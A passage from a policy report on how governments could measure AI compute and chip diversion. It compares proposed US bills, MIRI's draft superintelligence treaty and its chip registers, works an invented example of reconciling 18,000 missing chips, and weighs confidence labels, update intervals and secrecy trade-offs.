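Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would order assessments of this kind. The Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* would require measuring China's AI industry. Section 709 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require examining the risks of individual exports and agreements. The House's *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025) would require identifying which AI research and development is leaving the United States.

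| | China AI Power Report Act | Section 709 | AI Sovereignty Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Commerce and State Departments | Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Department |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment, then yearly for three years | At least 90 days before each licence or AI agreement | 240 days after enactment, then a yearly check for outdated strategies |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Published in full in the Federal Register |
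| Last clear step | Senators released the text in August 2026 | On the Senate calendar since 20 May 2026 | Sent to three House committees in September 2025 |
| Main omissions | Names of cloud providers, raw materials, most training data | Exports that need no licence, electricity, data, skilled people | Chip totals, cloud providers, electricity |

It is unclear whether any of them has advanced since. Congress has usually passed recent intelligence acts as part of the annual defence bill, so section 709 could still become law that way in December. Any of the three that is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

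The China AI Power Report Act comes closest to requiring a full assessment. The bill, sponsored by Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner, calls for a report on 16 subjects. The report would have to state how many AI chips foundries made for Chinese designers in the past year, name those foundries and forecast production for the next year. It would also give chip factories' monthly capacity, the percentage used for AI and the yield. Outsiders lack these figures when they try to estimate how many Ascend chips SMIC makes.

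The report would also cover the computing capacity of the five best-equipped Chinese organisations, where they got it, and the location and energy capacity of China's AI data centres. It would estimate how many chips under American export controls had reached China illegally and what share of the country's compute they supplied. The production figures would have to appear in the unclassified part, as far as protecting secret sources allowed, so that outside researchers could compare them with their own.

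The US Senate bill is weaker on rented compute. Its report would have to cover how much Chinese organisations use foreign cloud services and data centres but not which companies provide them, although it would have to name the companies behind diverted chips. The bill doesn't list gallium, photoresist or other materials. The report would include American and allied figures only as comparisons, so it would not give a world total. The bill also gives officials no new power to question companies, and directs them to reuse existing assessments where they can.

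In June, Representative James Moylan had proposed nearly the same report, to be written by Commerce alone, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

Section 709 would require an assessment before Commerce licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. Intelligence analysts would examine the receiving country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, any suspected earlier transfers and the likely uses. They would also judge whether American agencies and companies could detect a leak almost as it happened. This last requirement is particularly useful because analysts would have to state how good their information would be after the sale.

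But an assessment that starts with a licence misses everything that doesn't need one. Neither a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia nor an American researcher who takes a job abroad would trigger it. Model weights would rarely trigger it either, because the government abandoned the rule that would have required licences for them.

Read literally, section 709 would also create a lot of work for analysts, who would have to finish about two assessments every working day if Commerce issued 500 such licences a year. The 90-day wait could make some data centres miss the licence deadline in the November rule on rented compute. If section 709 took effect on 31 December 2026 and applied to pending applications, Commerce could not grant a licence before 31 March 2027, but data centres that already serve large Chinese tenants need theirs by 17 February. Congress could avoid both problems by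 accepting one assessment for a whole country or class of exports.

The AI Sovereignty Act focuses most on the movement of people between countries. Commerce would have to examine the role of foreigners who study or work in the United States and later join foreign organisations, and of Americans who work for such organisations. The report could not include information that identifies them. It would also cover partnerships with foreign companies and intellectual property that foreigners had bought, including from bankrupt firms. The US House of Representatives text defines AI technology broadly enough to include almost any hardware or software, but Commerce would have to report where development is happening, not how much computing power anyone has.

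### Who would do the analysis

A mandate is of little use if the government lacks people who can carry it out. Fist (2025), a policy director at the Institute for Progress, told a House committee that it did. DeepSeek had published its research, and officials knew that it used American chips, but its models still surprised them. A Huawei phone with an advanced SMIC chip had also surprised them in 2023. Fist wanted a permanent team that could interpret foreign chip specifications, predict the capabilities of unreleased models, and combine intelligence with information from American developers.

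He also wanted the team to include people who had worked on frontier models, many of whom are in their twenties. The median age of federal scientists and engineers was over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. Age is a poor measure of skill, but the comparison supports his point that ordinary federal hiring does not reach these people. He suggested placing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology because it can hire more flexibly and pay relatively well.

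The Institute for Progress made a more detailed proposal in August 2026. It would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier recommended a staff of 184, so this would be about $457,000 per post for all expenses, including salaries and equipment. CAISI would be able to place staff inside AI companies and would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI. It already has CAISI, the export licensing office and many of the government's semiconductor specialists, so a supply-chain team there would be close to the records it needed. However, Commerce also promotes American exports, so it might be reluctant to publish an assessment that made a profitable trade look dangerous.

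The institute proposes a joint intelligence team on Chinese technology, whose analysts could read raw reports from several agencies. It also wants the agencies to find large foreign concentrations of compute without the owners' help, using satellites, infrared sensors, human sources, intercepted communications and chip-sales accounting. It compares this search to how American intelligence on nuclear material supports international inspectors.

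This would be the best defence against a government that declared nine data centres and hid a tenth. It would be less useful for finding a secret project run by an American company, because the proposal is about foreign competitors. To find such a project, the team would need company reports or a court order.

### Declarations under MIRI's draft agreement

A government could learn much more if other countries agreed to a ban on ASI. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes such a ban, covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to move these clusters to declared sites and register the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

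The size limit follows from the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the draft uses. At 40% of that speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run must be reported. The limit is low enough to apply to a company with three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one building.

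The agreement's international agency would get at least 14 days' notice of any move of AI chips and a chance to watch it. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had thrown them away. Monitoring would begin with the manufacture of processors and high-bandwidth memory and follow the chips through packaging, sale and installation. Any factory the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

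Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They might use cameras, power measurements or devices in the hardware, or repeat part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result. If these methods were not good enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A majority of the agency's executive council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

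A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes the United States and China the council's first members and supports their independent checks on each other. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry. The technology for less intrusive checks is also immature. The Institute for Progress says that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by some optimistic counts, and proposes prizes, test equipment and a pilot data centre to speed up the work.

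A team could still use the simpler measures without a treaty. Large chip owners could report serial numbers and count broken chips separately, and inspectors could check a sample. These steps don't require countries to move their computers or let inspectors see what the computers are running.

### Explaining 18,000 missing chips

Suppose the combined records of a chipmaker and its distributors show 100,000 AI chips sold to a region by 30 September, and officials have located 82,000. All numbers in this example are invented. This initially leaves 18,000 chips unaccounted for, and the team then corrects both the sales count and the count of located chips.

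| Correction | Chips sold | Chips located |
|---|---|---|
| First count | 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Sales entered by both chipmaker and distributor | −4,000 | |
| Sold but still in transit on 30 September | −5,000 | |
| In storage, waiting for a building or power | | +6,000 |
| Away for repair | | +500 |
| Reported by both the owner and a reseller | | −1,500 |
| Corrected count | 91,000 | 87,000 |

The corrections reduce the gap to 4,000 chips. Storage, double-counted sales and late arrivals explain most of the original difference, but the last correction adds 1,500 chips to the gap. A team that looked only for innocent explanations would have missed those chips and reported a gap of 2,500.

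Even 4,000 is an estimate. Suppose the team found the duplicate sales by examining a random sample of 500 entries, of which 20 were duplicates. That is 4%, with a 95% margin of about 1.7 percentage points, or 1,700 chips in the full records. The team also estimated 12,000 of the located chips from the power supply to their buildings, which could be wrong by 25%, or 3,000 chips. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is

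√(1,700² + 3,000²) ≈ 3,400,

so the true gap is probably between about 600 and 7,400 chips.

None of this proves diversion, because the missing chips could be in small clusters that nobody has to report. Investigators can learn more from how the missing chips are distributed among buyers than from how many are missing. If the 4,000 chips are spread evenly over 200 buyers, clerical mistakes are a likely cause. If one new company bought 3,600 of them and its registered address is an accountant's office, officials should ask to see the servers. Finding the chips' serial numbers in a forbidden country would be much better evidence of diversion.

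Even if the gap were zero, some hardware could be unaccounted for. A dishonest owner could show inspectors the same servers at two sites on different days, unless the inspectors recorded the serial numbers.

The remainder still deserves attention because 4,000 of the example chips from earlier sections could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, which exceeds the Sanders–Casar threshold.

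### Finding errors in the assessment

| Error | How it shows | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | New company accounts or site photographs disagree with the total | Put a date on every figure |
| Re-exports counted twice | Regional totals add up to more than factories produced | Match serial numbers or subtract re-exports |
| Hidden ownership | Separate buyers share directors, lenders or repair contacts | Compare company, loan and warranty records |
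| Reliance on interested firms | Several sources lead back to one company's announcement | Find a source with different interests |
| False precision | One exact number changes greatly under a reasonable new assumption | Repeat the calculation with high and low values |

Ownership registers reveal only some hidden links. In Britain, shareholders normally have to appear on the public register of people with significant control only if they hold more than 25% of a company, so five allied investors with 20% each might all stay off it. A lender can also have influence without owning shares. Alibaba's link to Megaspeed came through a subsidiary's loan, so a search of shareholders would not have found it.

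Companies can have reasons to overstate or understate their resources. A neocloud seeking investment benefits from announcing a large number of chips, but the same company might report a small number to avoid regulation. A team can compare the two statements. It should also be wary when a company is the only source for claims about its own success. Fist complains that Washington's first response to DeepSeek depended on the company's own analysis of its models.

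Officials may also ask for more precision than anyone can provide. The AI Sovereignty Act would have Commerce identify trends in offshoring, investment and migration for at least the next 30 years. A team could describe several possible futures, but a single forecast of AI investment in 2056 would be little better than a guess.

### Confidence and update intervals

A report should separate how likely a statement is from how good the evidence for it is. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 75%, and American analysts use it for 55% to 80%. Both also describe their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending mainly on their sources and reasoning. Analysts can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but they may give a 50% chance that a government is hiding a data centre because they know almost nothing about it.

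In the example above, the team could report about 4,000 unexplained chips, with a range of 600 to 7,400. It could state moderate confidence in this estimate because inspectors checked most of the located chips directly. It should say separately that it has too little evidence to judge whether anyone smuggled the unexplained chips. Giving both judgements one confidence label would lead ministers to think the smuggling claim is as well supported as the count.

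How often to update a figure depends on how fast it changes. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch found for 8-bit operations in November 2026, then after t years the true total is

2.6ᵗ × the published total.

The total is about 27% higher after three months, 61% higher after six and 160% higher after a year. The yearly reports in the China AI Power Report Act would therefore be badly out of date for much of the time before the next report, while the 90-day register in the MIRI draft would omit about a fifth of the current total by the end of each period.

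| Information | Reasonable interval |
|---|---|
| Large changes in who uses a provider's chips | Within a few days |
| Installed chips and chips in storage | Every three months |
| Memory and packaging output | Every three months |
| Gains from better algorithms | Every six months |
| Time needed to replace a supplier | Every year, and after a major new factory or export rule |

These intervals are judgements. A small team could publish one full assessment a year and update only the compute figures each quarter. When it corrects an old number, it should correct the whole series, or readers may mistake the correction for growth.

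### Cost, secrecy and exposed weak points

An assessment would cost the public little compared with what the industry spends. The $84 million proposed for CAISI, most of which would fund work other than counting chips, is about 0.2% of Epoch's estimate for the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The cost to companies depends mostly on who has to report. A threshold of 16 H100s might be necessary to enforce a treaty, but it would burden universities and hospitals that pose little risk. An assessment could begin at 1,000 H100s, since anyone with fewer would need most of a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to combine the holdings of linked companies, or a large owner could avoid reporting by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

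Commercial secrecy is a harder problem because there are few suppliers. Suppose two providers own all 100,000 chips in a country. If the government publishes the total, the provider with 60,000 can work out that its rival has 40,000. Statistical agencies normally withhold such totals, but in this industry they would have to withhold many of the most useful ones. Publishing wide ranges or waiting six months would reduce the harm. A long delay would also make the figures less useful, so ministers would need to receive the current ones confidentially.

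A central register would also attract spies, because it might show where every large cluster was, who used it and how well it was protected. Officials could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving detailed customer files with the providers and inspecting a random sample. This works only if providers keep honest records, so the team would need the power to visit them at short notice.

Publication could also help an attacker. The importance of ASML and TSMC is well known, but a report might identify an obscure chemical plant whose loss would stop memory production for months. A rival could then stockpile the chemical before a dispute, or a saboteur could attack the plant. The British draft and two of the American proposals allow a restricted annex for such details.

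If the whole assessment were secret, outsiders could not find mistakes and legislators could not tell whether the estimates were improving. The US Senate bill addresses this by listing figures that belong in the unclassified part, which makes it harder for officials to hide an embarrassing number in the annex. A British team could likewise publish national totals, ranges, methods and corrections, and restrict information about single sites, customers and intelligence sources. It might also withhold the regional gaps between chips sold and chips located, because smugglers could use them to see where the records are weakest.
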